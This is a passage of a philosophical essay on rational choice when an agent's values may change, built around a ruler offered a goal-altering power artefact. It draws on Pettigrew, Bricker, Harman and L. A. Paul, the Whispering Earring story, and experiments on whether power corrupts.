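In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) draws the same lesson from a harder case, in which a person will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. Bykvist holds that a life should be judged by how the person feels about it while leading it. So if the ruler refused and felt horror at conquest for the rest of her life, that horror would not count against the life she would have led as a conqueror.

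Both accounts concern prudence, or what is best for a person over a whole life. Bricker leaves open whether it is rational to be prudent. The ruler could agree that accepting would give her the more satisfying life and still refuse, because she cares more about the provinces than about being satisfied.

### Three solutions that Pettigrew rejects

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks how people should choose rationally when their values may change. One of his main examples is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She now prefers conservation, which would give her some freedom to direct her own work. But she has reason to think police training would make her value conformity more, and that she would then be slightly happier as a police officer than she would have been in conservation.

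The Unchanging Utility Solution, as Pettigrew calls it, denies that Aneri's basic values would change. It works well for tastes. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays should order chocolate for Friday, because all week they value the pleasure of eating, and only its source changes. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, joked that he didn't want to learn to like it because then he would end up eating it.

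It is harder to say what Aneri values throughout. The best candidate is always getting what she approves of at the time. Pettigrew makes two objections to this. A novelist may spend years writing a book, longing to have written it, and stop caring once she finishes. She would never have what she wanted while she wanted it, but it would be strange to call her irrational for writing the book. The proposal also requires people to accept any change of values, however large, if it leaves them better satisfied. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something while being willing to give it up so easily.

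The Utility of Utility Solution relies on preferences about preferences. One of Pettigrew's characters values only seriousness but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity, so he has a reason to spend time with a friend who values it. But these higher-level preferences can change too. The ruler presumably wants to be someone who cares about hunger, and her later self may be glad to be someone who cares about ruling. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher-level preference should take priority when the two levels conflict, since a person could make them agree by changing either one.

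According to the One True Utility Solution, a person's values are opinions about what is objectively valuable. The problem then becomes what to believe, and a forecast of later values may be evidence about the truth. Pettigrew points out that not every later opinion deserves trust. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may expect to believe soon that they are floating in outer space, but that gives them no reason to believe it now. He rejects the solution mainly because it requires too many objective facts. Most people would agree that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but the solution also needs facts about exactly how much better or worse self-direction is than conformity, or physics than music.

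### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew's own proposal treats a person's past, present and possible future selves as members of a group who must decide together. He supports it with an argument from fairness. If one member chose for everyone using her own best-informed beliefs, the others could hardly complain, because they all want their beliefs to be true. If she used only her own values, they could, because values don't aim at a shared target in this way. The person deciding should therefore use her present beliefs but take a weighted average of the selves' utilities:

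U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and each Uᵢ is the utility that one self assigns to the outcome in which it exists. Suppose Aneri now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5, and would rate police work at 10 after training. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α, joining the police is worth 3α + 10(1 − α). This is more than the 5 she assigns to conservation if α is below 5/7.

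Pettigrew thinks that rationality places very few limits on the weights, but he discusses several considerations that might guide people's choice. Equal weights would make a person's decisions feel alien, because the person would have to serve selves with whom they have little in common. Equal weights also face what he calls the Stoic objection. Suppose someone can either make their society slightly less oppressive or learn to approve of the oppression. If they would approve strongly enough, then under equal weights they should learn to approve, which Pettigrew finds intolerable.

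He suggests that people give more weight to selves they are more closely connected to, an idea he takes from Parfit. Selves may be connected by shared memories and beliefs, by shared values, or by sacrifices that one made for another's benefit. To show the importance of shared values, he retells Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. The young man signs a document giving the land to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because in an important sense he is no longer the man she made the promise to.

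Past selves can also have a claim because of what they sacrificed. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a young woman is slightly inclined not to go to university, but she goes because her dead grandmother, who had given up a great deal for her education, wanted her to. Pettigrew thinks this is a good reason, and that people may give weight to their own past selves' wishes for the same reason. The ruler's later self would owe its power to her earlier self, so it might reasonably give the earlier self's goals some weight, but Pettigrew's account doesn't require it to.

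If each self gives itself the most weight, a person's decisions will tend to reverse as time passes. Pettigrew admits that other people can exploit this. Someone whose preference changes from one musical to another between morning and afternoon may pay for a ticket to the first and then pay again to swap it for a ticket to the second, which they could have had for nothing. He denies that this makes them irrational, because no other set of preferences would serve them better in every choice they might face.

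### Choosing one's own preferences

In 2021 the economists Bernheim, Braghieri, Martínez-Marquina and Zuckerman published a model of people who choose their own preferences. A consumer selects the *worldview* through which she will judge her experiences, which may be a mixture of several *pure* worldviews, but she can't bind her later selves. According to Liu (2026), in *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences*, she values a future act at

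λ × (its utility by her present worldview) + (1 − λ) × (its utility by her worldview at that time)

The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and a high λ means she has little *mindset flexibility*. At λ = 1 she would judge the future entirely by her present goals, and at λ = 0 she would judge it like the hedonistic agent Everitt and colleagues described.

If the ruler uses this formula, accepting the artefact is worth

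−50λ + 70(1 − λ) = 70 − 120λ

If she refuses, her goals stay the same and modest aid is worth 10 to her both now and later. She therefore accepts when λ is below 0.5. At λ = 0.4 accepting is worth 22, and at λ = 0.6 it is worth −2. The model describes how a consumer with a given λ will choose, but it provides no reason to have one λ rather than another.

Bernheim and his co-authors conjectured that people with low mindset flexibility would end up with pure worldviews. Liu disproves this with an example that has two pure worldviews and three possible acts. The example could describe someone who sees equal merit in two rival causes.

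| Act | First worldview | Second worldview | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for the first cause | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Work for the second cause | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Stay out of both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With her mixed worldview, she stays out of both causes. If she converted to the first worldview, she would work for the first cause and rate that at 1, but she now rates it at −1. Converting is therefore worth (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ to her, while staying out is worth 0.

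If λ is below one half, she converts to one of the two worldviews at the first opportunity and never goes back. If λ is above one half, she stays out of both causes for good, and neither worldview ever makes up more than three quarters of her mixture. She stays out even though converting carries no penalty and would leave her more satisfied. At exactly one half, either outcome is possible. The threshold depends on how bad each cause is by the other worldview's standards. If the table had −7 in place of −3, she would convert only if λ were below a quarter.

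The result also depends on both worldviews giving staying out exactly the same value. Suppose instead that each act the person might choose has one pure worldview that values it more than all the others do. Liu proves that any stable pattern of choices then leads towards a pure worldview, whatever λ is. But if the values are almost tied, the person will very probably stay out of both causes for a long time first.

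Liu's undecided person has more freedom than the ruler, who can only accept or reject u1. But both have the option of becoming someone more satisfied, and both refuse that option if they give enough weight to what their later self would do.

### Pills that make people easy to please

If later satisfaction counts, people can gain by increasing it without improving anything they now care about. Bricker imagines a *complacency pill*, which makes anyone who takes it completely satisfied with their life, whatever happens. Suppose the pill would make the ruler rate modest aid at 100 instead of 10, without giving the provinces any more food. Taking it would be worth 10λ + 100(1 − λ) = 100 − 90λ, which is more than 10 for every λ below 1.

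That might be harmless, since the provinces would lose nothing. But suppose the pill would also make her stop sending aid. She now rates that outcome at −100, and after taking the pill she would rate it at 1,000. Taking it is then worth 1,000 − 1,100λ, so she should take it unless λ is at least 0.9. For any λ below 1, she should take the pill if its effect is strong enough. Most people would think something had gone wrong if a ruler who wanted to end a famine concluded that she should make herself enjoy it.

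Bykvist's restriction works for a related pill. In another of Bricker's examples, a pill makes its user the willing slave of a wicked master. The slave has a miserable life but always prefers whatever actually happens to whatever might have happened. If the slave's comparison of the two lives settled the matter, slavery would count as better. On Bykvist's view, the slave's opinion of a free life doesn't count, because the slave never leads one. Bykvist instead compares how the slave feels about slavery with how a free person would feel about freedom, and freedom comes out better. But this doesn't help with the complacency pill, because people who take it are satisfied with their lives while they lead them.

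Bricker replies that a sharp enough break in someone's preferences amounts to death. If so, taking the pill is a kind of suicide, and the satisfaction that follows belongs to somebody else. He adds that personal identity may come in degrees, which a full theory would have to take into account. His argument gives the ruler a reason to refuse an artefact that would change her overnight, but less reason to refuse one that would change her slowly, as the Ring does, although she might end up with the same goals. If she cares about what will happen to the provinces, the speed of the change shouldn't matter so much.

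Pettigrew would reduce the weight of a later self as its values moved further from the present ones. He expects this to stop an extremely satisfied later self from dominating the decision, but that depends on how fast the weight falls. Suppose the later self has weight w and rates conquest at L. Accepting is then worth

−50(1 − w) + Lw = −50 + w(L + 50)

The last bracket is the gap between the two selves' ratings of conquest. If the gap is 120 and the weight w is 0.3, accepting is worth −14 and the ruler refuses. Suppose a second artefact would change her more, making the gap 480. If w fell to a quarter of its previous value, accepting would still be worth −14. But if w fell only by half, accepting would be worth 22, and she would take the artefact that changed her more after refusing the one that changed her less. To rule this out, w has to fall by at least the factor by which the gap grows,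 but Pettigrew leaves the choice of weights largely to the agent.

Pettigrew also considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values, such as approval of oppression. This would presumably exclude a conqueror. But it requires a way to tell which values are impermissible, and he notes that it doesn't help in milder cases, where we would only accuse someone of selling out.

A better reason for the ruler to give her later self little weight is that this self will exist only if she accepts the power. Someone who expects to lose interest in charity by retirement will become that later self whatever they decide today, so that self can complain if they ignore its wishes. If the ruler refuses, she will never become a conqueror who could complain. Pettigrew's argument from fairness therefore gives her no reason to become one, though it might oblige her to consider the conqueror's wishes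 once she has decided to accept.

Later satisfaction also matters more for some goals than for others. The person ordering ice cream wants to enjoy it, so it makes sense to order what they will enjoy on the day. The ruler's goal, like Gandhi's, concerns other people, and her later contentment would not help them. An artefact that changed only her tastes might be worth accepting for the pleasure it would bring, but this one would change more than her tastes.

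### Putting two selves on one scale

Every formula that combines u0 with u1 assumes that 70 means as much to the later self as to the present one. But the zero point and unit of each self's scale are arbitrary, and changing them can change the ruler's decision, as the next table shows.

| Numbers used for the later self | Its value for conquest | Accept if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 70 | 0.5 |
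| All doubled | 140 | 0.68 |
| All reduced by 60 | 10 | Never |
| Both selves scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) | 1 | 0.6 |

The zero point of u1 matters here because accepting and refusing lead to different later selves, so adding a constant to u1 changes the value of only one option. If the ruler were going to acquire u1 whatever she did, the constant would change the value of both options equally and make no difference to her decision. Pettigrew shows that his rule therefore needs a common zero as well as a common unit. Liu makes a similar point about chosen preferences. Adding different constants to different worldviews can change which one the consumer chooses, so it is a substantive assumption that staying out has the same value under both.

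Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with first raising the problem of comparing utilities between selves, and considers several solutions. The economist John Harsanyi proposed comparing two people by imagining being each of them in turn. Pettigrew doubts this will work when values change greatly, and notes that the philosopher L. A. Paul denies that people can imagine such future selves well enough.

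The last row of the table uses the *zero-one rule*, which assigns each self's worst outcome a value of 0 and its best outcome a value of 1. Pettigrew objects that someone could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by thinking of worse things that could happen instead.

We also can't rely on finding outcomes whose value stays the same. Aneri may say that she likes chocolate ice cream as much as ever, but a complete outcome includes her job as well as her dessert, and she will value the job differently. At most, she can say that chocolate still adds the same amount of value to her day, which gives her old and new value scales a common unit but not a common zero.

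Pettigrew's own solution is for the later self to compare how much an outcome has risen in its ratings with the gap it used to see between two outcomes. Two suitable judgements of this kind are enough to fix both the zero and the unit of its scale. The ruler's later self might say that conquest had risen by twice the old gap between conquest and modest aid, which is 2 × 60 = 120, and that compromise had risen by a third of the old gap between modest aid and compromise, which is 30 ÷ 3 = 10. The later self's ratings would then be 70 for conquest and 50 for compromise.

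This asks less of people than measuring the absolute strength of a desire, but the judgements are still hard to check. The later self has to remember how much it once hated conquest, and its memory may have changed along with its goals. The ruler also needs the answer before she decides, when she can only guess what her later self would say. Her guess is likely to be less reliable the more the two selves differ. If she judges only by u0, she doesn't need to make this comparison.

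## Telling a corrupted goal from an improved one

If the ruler judges every change by the goals she has now, she will refuse much more than the artefact. *The Desire Machine*, an essay on what makes a life go well, points out that by this standard nobody should have given up their childhood desires. Yet most people are glad their education changed their interests, and many parents think having children taught them to care about better things. Anyone who welcomes those changes but refuses the Ring needs a way to distinguish them from the changes the Ring would cause.

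### Learning

Perhaps the welcome changes to an agent's goals are the ones that come from learning. A student who grows to love music can hear things in it that they used to miss, whereas Tolkien's Ring changes its bearer's goals without his learning anything.

It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. Petersen (2016) calls this problem Hume's dilemma in *Superintelligence as superethical*. If an agent changes a final goal for a reason, that reason must appeal to some other standard, which then seems to have been the agent's real goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing.

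Petersen thinks that people learn new goals all the time. When the miser Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think that his fundamental values have changed and that he is better for it. Even if we say that he always wanted happiness and has only found a better way to get it, happiness is so vague a goal that working out what it consists of hardly differs from choosing new goals. Petersen suggests that the standard in such cases is coherence, meaning that people adjust their beliefs and goals to fit one another without treating any of them as fixed.

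A coherent set of goals can still be terrible. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who consistently seeks as much suffering as possible, and *The Desire Machine* mentions that Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted his other desires well. Requiring coherence would also rule out some good changes, since an adult's desires are seldom a coherent extension of those they had at age five.

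Learning in the ordinary sense doesn't separate good changes in goals from bad ones either. Suppose an artefact showed the ruler true reports of every crime people in the provinces had committed, and nothing else, until she no longer cared whether they starved. She would have learned a great deal, but her goals would be worse. Conversely, a father whose depression lifts after treatment may start to care about his children again without learning anything new about them.

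### What the present self would approve of

The ruler could instead ask whether she would approve of a change if she knew all the relevant facts. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* gives an example in which you expect your views on immigration to become less liberal over the next 20 years, and can choose now which policy your country will have then. According to the post, you should choose a liberal policy because you regard your later values as mistaken. You needn't think your later tastes are wrong, however. If a new water park has a 20-year waiting list and you expect to have lost interest by then, you shouldn't pay to join the list.

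The ruler sees her later wish for conquest the way the liberal sees the later illiberal views. But an illiberal person who expected to become more liberal could reject that change just as firmly. The cruel agent who turns down an artefact that would make it kind might know every relevant fact and still disapprove of the change. Informed approval shows which changes suit an agent's present goals, so if those goals are bad, the agent will approve of the wrong changes.

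It is also unclear how much the ruler would have to know. Learning casualty figures and harvest forecasts would not change her goals. But if she also had to know what it is like to enjoy ruling a conquered country, she might learn this only by doing it, and the experience might change what she approves of.

### Wanting to have a desire

Preferences about preferences are also called *second-order desires*. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made them central to his account of what a person is in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. The willing addict is content with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

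Frankfurt's addicts suggest judging a new desire by whether the person wants to have it, though Frankfurt himself was not trying to sort good desires from bad ones. This test explains why someone might take up running in the hope of coming to enjoy it, and why the unwilling addict would welcome a cure. The willing addict is a counterexample, because he wants to have a desire that may be ruining him. So is a young officer who admires tyrants and wishes he were more ruthless. The test can also miss an improvement, since Scrooge became a better man without first wishing to be generous.

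The test is even less use after the change, because the artefact may have altered the ruler's desires at both levels.

### Being glad of it later

The last test is whether the later self will be glad of the change. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, starts with a case where this test seems to work. She is deciding whether to write a paper or go to a film, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she writes, and concludes that she should. She then imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and feel happy with them. She would be glad afterwards that she had taken the drug, but that is no reason to take it.

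The test still fails if drugs are excluded. Harman describes a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad that he exists, and her attitude will be neither unreasonable nor misinformed. Harman still thinks she should wait, because having a child now would make her education and much of her later life harder. If she waits, she will probably be glad of that too, because she will love the child she has later.

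Harman argues that what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. The mother's love makes her preference reasonable once the child exists, but at fourteen she doesn't yet have that love. Being glad later is good evidence for a choice only when it shows that the choice was the best one, as it does with the paper. Harman makes a similar argument about parents who decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and come to love the deaf adult he becomes, though she acknowledges that her view of that choice is controversial.

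Harman's example of joining the army reserves is closer to the ruler's case. The recruit now likes to challenge authority and doesn't mind being lazy, but expects to become tough and obedient and to value both traits. Harman denies that this expectation is a good reason to join. The ruler has even less reason to rely on her later gladness, because the artefact will make her glad however badly the provinces fare.

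### Matching one's expected opinions

Some philosophers hold that people's present attitudes should match the ones they expect to have. The principle for beliefs, which Bas van Fraassen defended, is called *Reflection*. As *Desire Reflection* states it,

P₁(A | P₂(A) = x) = x

where P₁ is how confident you are now and P₂ is how confident you will be later. If you learned that tomorrow you will be 90% sure of rain on Sunday, you should be 90% sure of it today. This makes sense if tomorrow's opinion will be a rational response to evidence, because knowing that such evidence exists is itself evidence of rain.

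The principle fails when something other than evidence will change your mind. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you will take it tonight, you shouldn't start believing now that you can fly. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who also foresaw a time when he would not be thinking properly.

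One argument for Reflection is that people who violate it can lose money whatever happens. Suppose you are 1% sure today that you can fly. A bookmaker buys from you, for one cent, a ticket that pays a dollar if you can, and sells it back to you for 99 cents tomorrow, when you are drugged and 99% sure. You lose 98 cents whether or not you can fly. This seems to be a reason to avoid betting while drugged, not a reason to change your mind today. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that someone who violates Reflection but later revises their beliefs properly need not face a sure loss, unless we make doubtful assumptions about their infallibility.

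Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, extends the idea to desires. He holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and proposes that she should want something now as much as she expects to want it later. Her tastes may still change. If she likes bananas best today but expects to like oranges best tomorrow, she shouldn't now want a banana for tomorrow's lunch.

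*Desire Reflection* gives a counterexample. For a dollar, Mary can buy a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, an administrative error still gives her a one in 10,000 chance of winning. Later, she learns whether she has won, but has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whether she has won or lost, she will hope that she didn't spend the dollar. Mary can therefore be certain beforehand that she will wish she hadn't bought the ticket, even though buying it is obviously rational.

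Even without this problem, Arntzenius's principle would not help the ruler. According to *Regrets?* (2009), the basic idea behind it concerns desires a person will acquire "by rational means". If an artefact is not such a means, the principle doesn't apply to her, and she can't find out whether it is unless she can already tell a good change from a bad one.

### Values that nobody can know in advance

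The ruler knows what her later self will want, but the philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people facing large changes usually know this about themselves. Her paper *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like, whichever choice they make. People who have never had a child don't know what having their own is like. The experience may also change what they care about, so even if they could picture it accurately, they might not know how much they would come to value it.

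Paul rejects only the method of imagining the outcomes and assigning values to them on that basis, and does not conclude that nobody can make the decision rationally (quoted in Rushton, *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*). *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) argues that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child. They might, for instance, rely on what parents report, although those parents are also judging by the values that parenthood gave them. Rushton adds that someone who refuses every such change from their early twenties will still be a different person by middle age.

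Paul's problem is most serious when people choose a life for what it will be like to live it. The ruler rates conquest at −50 because of what it would do to the provinces, so she doesn't need to know how it feels to be a conqueror. Gandhi likewise doesn't need to know what it is like to enjoy murder to refuse the pill.

The philosopher Agnes Callard gives a different answer from Paul's. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work towards values they don't yet fully grasp. For example, a student may take a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet give music's real value as the reason for listening, and may need a good grade or a small treat to get through a symphony. But the student already sees the grade or treat as an inadequate reason and expects to find a better one. Callard thinks such a person acts rationally, guided by a partial understanding that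 improves along the way.

This describes many changes that people welcome, and it differs from the ruler's case in two ways. The student regards their present indifference to music as a defect, whereas the ruler doesn't think her concern about hunger is one. The student can also stop if the music still seems worthless. But gradual effort can also lead to bad values. A recruit to a violent sect may begin with a dim sense that its teachings are profound, work hard to understand them, and find each stage more convincing than the last.

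### If the ruler is unsure of her own goals

None of these tests is reliable, but the ruler might still suspect that her present goals are mistaken. Suppose she thinks that one of the two utility functions is the right one, and gives probability r to its being u1. Accepting the artefact, which leads to conquest, is then worth

70r − 50(1 − r) = 120r − 50

Refusing leads to modest aid, which is worth 10 if u0 is right and 0 if u1 is right:

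10(1 − r) + 0r = 10 − 10r

Accepting is better when 130r is more than 60, so r must be above 6/13, or about 46%. The threshold was 50% when she gave weight to her later self's satisfaction. It is lower here because u1 now also applies to refusing, and modest aid is worth nothing under u1.

The result still depends on the two functions having a common unit, so doubling every number under u1 would lower the threshold to 30%. It no longer depends on a common zero, because u1 now applies to both options.

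Even if r is high enough for her to accept, she needn't be content with conquest. At r = 0.5, the outcomes have the same values as they did for a person who gave equal weight to both functions, and relief is still worth far more. She would therefore have good reason to look for a way to bind her later self.

The calculation assumes that goals can be right or wrong. Some philosophers go further and hold that a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as they expect it to be good. Many people think David Lewis proved this *desire-as-belief* thesis inconsistent with standard decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that his proof relied on an assumption that is itself inconsistent with the version of the theory he used. The paper also refutes any form of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness. The ruler can do her calculation without the thesis,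 but there must still be some fact for r to be about.

She also needs evidence, which she could get by examining the arguments for conquest while she still has her present goals, studying what happened to other conquered provinces, or consulting people who have never used the artefact and have nothing to gain. She might also discover that her own goals conflict. Petersen discusses a proposal that a machine uncertain in this way should weight each possible utility function by the probability that it is the right one. He admits that it is a mystery how anyone would specify what makes a function right, or how the machine would update the probabilities, and the ruler has the same difficulty.

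The artefact's effect on her cannot provide the evidence. It will make her approve of conquest whether or not conquest is right, so if r is 25% before she learns this, it should be 25% afterwards. Now suppose she is going to study with a teacher whose students come to share the teacher's goals 90% of the time when those goals are right, but only 30% of the time when they are wrong. If she somehow learned in advance that she would be persuaded, r should rise to

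(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 0.5

That would be enough for her to accept conquest. The teacher's influence is evidence because it depends on whether the goals are right. An artefact's influence could be evidence in the same way if she knew that a wise maker had built it to work only on people whose goals needed correcting. But she would have to learn that from some other source, and her later self's certainty would not be evidence.

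### The Whispering Earring

In a story in Scott Alexander's *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), a magical earring gives advice that is always better than what its wearer would have thought of. It has no aims of its own and recommends whatever will make the wearer happiest. Its first advice to every wearer is "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer keeps it on, it advises only on major decisions at first, then on breakfast, and finally on individual muscle movements, which the wearer learns to make by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and well loved, with large, happy families. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted following the earring's advice, but priests preparing the bodies for burial found that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, had wasted away.

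Readers disagree about whether the wearers' goals change at all. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring* argues that the story shows no sign of this, since no gentle person turns cruel and no poet becomes a dentist. If people with almost no neocortex still love their families and like the same breakfasts, their memories and values must be somewhere, presumably in the earring. On this reading, the earring has moved the wearer's mind from the brain to a better place, and the first warning is for people who would regard the move as death. The essay compares the earring to medication for attention deficit disorder, which helps people do what they already wanted to.

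A reader of the version on LessWrong objects that the earring makes different decisions from the wearer's, rather than the same decisions in a different physical medium. If the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a computer's moves, he would win more games but do less of the playing himself. A commenter on *Sadly the whispering earring* points out that it's unclear from the story whether wearers' personalities change. The earring would presumably recommend acting out of character if that would make the wearer happier, and a wearer who had handed over control of their muscles might not notice.

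The dispute is partly about what a preference is. The wearer's preferences may have survived intact if they are patterns of choice, but if they are judgements, it is unclear whether anyone is still making them once the neocortex is gone. The later self may then have no utility function of its own. The wearer's original goals also matter, because the earring can help someone who wants to be rich but can't solve a puzzle for someone who wants to solve it unaided. When a reader said that they wouldn't care who was living such a good life, Alexander asked whether they would swallow a worm that ate their brain, took over their goals, and then lived a similar but better life.

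The post that prompted the LessWrong discussion describes a milder, real case. Its writer had been using the AI model Claude as a diary and adviser, was getting much more done, and expected to lose a perfectionist streak and be happy about it. The writer adds, "I'm sad about losing that part of me now," but judges the sacrifice worthwhile. Neither that judgment nor the expected happiness shows whether the perfectionism was worth keeping.

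The earring's record is less reassuring than it looks. The essay in its defence concedes that wearers may have been unable to express regret, because the earring came to direct their movements. The records also contain no one who disobeyed the earring without regretting it, yet everyone who kept it on had disobeyed its first advice, which was to take it off. Either the records leave that advice out, or everyone who kept the earring regretted it. That was also the only advice they heard before the earring had begun to change them.

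## Whether power changes goals, and whether people foresee it

The ruler's calculations have assumed that she knows how the artefact may change her goals and how likely each change is. The nearest real case is that of people who are about to gain power over others. Three different processes would each lead powerful people to behave badly, so the saying that power corrupts may not help them predict even the direction in which their goals would change.

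Power might change what people want (*corruption*), or it might only let them act on goals they already had (*disclosure*). Or people with bad goals might be more likely to gain power (*selection*). Only corruption fits the definition of an artefact. If a ruler who turns conqueror had wanted conquest all along, power gave her new options but did not change u0, and she was mistaken about what u0 contained.

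### Experiments that assign power

Researchers can rule out selection by assigning power at random. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) had 162 business students in Switzerland act as leaders, dividing real money between themselves and anonymous followers in the same room. A leader could keep the default division, give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points at a total cost of 60 to the followers. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180 in total. The researchers counted the two options that enriched the leader but reduced the total payout as corrupt.

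Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later used the same payoffs, in euros, with 149 leaders at another European university (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table gives the share of leaders who made a corrupt choice.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
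| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

The effect of a fourth option replicated, but the effect of extra followers did not.

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% named the corrupt option. All the leaders began with one follower and three options. After the fifth round, 72 leaders chosen at random gained two more followers, and after the tenth they gained the fourth option. Among leaders who had rejected corruption beforehand, 47% of those with low power made no corrupt choice in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with high power. Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but power affected them just as much. Power had the strongest effect on leaders with high testosterone.

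The wider literature is less clear. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found no significant overall effect of temporary power on how helpfully people behave. Power made participants 0.75 standard deviations more helpful when other people could see their behaviour. It seemed to make them 0.37 standard deviations less helpful when nobody could, though that result just missed significance. This looks more like concern for reputation than a change of goals. The figures call for some caution, because the paper lists confidence intervals for several studies that don't contain the study's own estimate, apparently because of sign errors.

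Effects of this kind can also shrink when researchers repeat the work. *When those who know do share* reports three experiments on whether assigned power makes people withhold important information. The correlation fell from 0.24 in the first experiment to 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third.

### What a short task can show about lasting goals

Even a reliable effect in such a game needn't mean that anyone's goals changed. Suppose a leader minds the worst-off follower losing a point as much as losing one himself. With one follower, he won't take the 50 extra points, because the follower would lose 60. With three followers, each loses only 20, so he takes the points. Another leader feels guilty about taking anything extra, and the guilt is as bad for him as losing 100 points, so he would take an extra 150 points but not an extra 50. Both leaders would look corrupted by power, although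 their goals stay the same throughout.

Bendahan and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the leader's gain at five sixths of the followers' total loss. That works for leaders who weigh total gains against total losses, but not for the two just described. A better test of corruption would be to take the power away, offer everyone the same choices, and offer them again months later.

Some experiments have measured attitudes as well as choices. Mead and colleagues (2018) told half of 206 participants that they would be the boss in a group task and then gave them a test of narcissism. Among people with high testosterone, the prospect of being boss raised scores for entitlement and exploitativeness. Giurge and colleagues gave their leaders moral dilemmas unrelated to the money. Leaders with three followers relied less on principles of justice, scoring about 7 points lower on a scale of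 0 to 100, although they were no greedier in the game. But participants in both studies took these tests while they had power or expected to have it, so the results may reflect a temporary state of mind.

That explanation is even more likely when the power is imaginary, because few people's fundamental preferences could change in the time it takes to describe an imaginary workday. Zheng and Guinote (2022), in *How power affects moral judgments*, had students describe a typical day as either a managing director or an employee. Those who imagined being directors then gave more rule-based answers to a dilemma about a doctor, averaging 6.3 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.4 for those who imagined being employees.

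Elections give people longer-lasting power, and close elections assign it almost at random. Enemark and colleagues (2016) recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost, and had them play games that measured reciprocity. Holding office made them reciprocate more. Since winners and losers faced the same choices in the games, this is better evidence that power can change people than the leadership experiments provide. The change isn't clearly for the worse, because politicians need reciprocity for honest bargains as well as bribery.

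### Who wants power and who gets it

There is also good evidence for selection. *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) reports five studies with 1,366 participants. In one, 179 employees threw a virtual die five times and needed a total of 14 to qualify for well-paid extra work. The program always gave them 12, but 35% lied and reported 14 or more. Employees with power at work were more likely to lie, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for dominance, meaning how forcefully each person pursued their own way. Dominant people were more likely both to hold power and to lie. When the researchers assigned power themselves, its effects on dishonesty were inconsistent.

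Some people also want power for its own sake. In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) recruited 1,800 people in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Participants first chose between giving two strangers 2,000 points each and giving one of them 3,000 and the other a smaller amount. The researchers adjusted the smaller amount until a participant was indifferent between the two divisions. This worked for 1,514 people, who could then pay to choose between those divisions for two new strangers, or pay to have someone else choose. Because they were indifferent between the outcomes and nobody was watching, all they could gain from choosing was the power itself.

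Of the 1,514 people, 41.4% paid to keep the choice, giving up 8.2% of their endowment on average, and 18.8% paid to avoid it. The rest would pay for neither. People who valued the power more cared less about equality when dividing the points and had more favourable views of authoritarian government. Such people presumably try harder to gain power in real life, but Gomez-Martinez and Herz didn't test whether they gain more of it. Some contests also favour the dishonest directly. In *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior*, participants competed for power by reporting their dice rolls, and they reported higher numbers than honest reporting would have produced.

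Power may still corrupt people, but the evidence that bad behaviour is associated with wanting and holding power is stronger than the evidence that power gives people worse goals.

### What selection should do to the ruler's confidence

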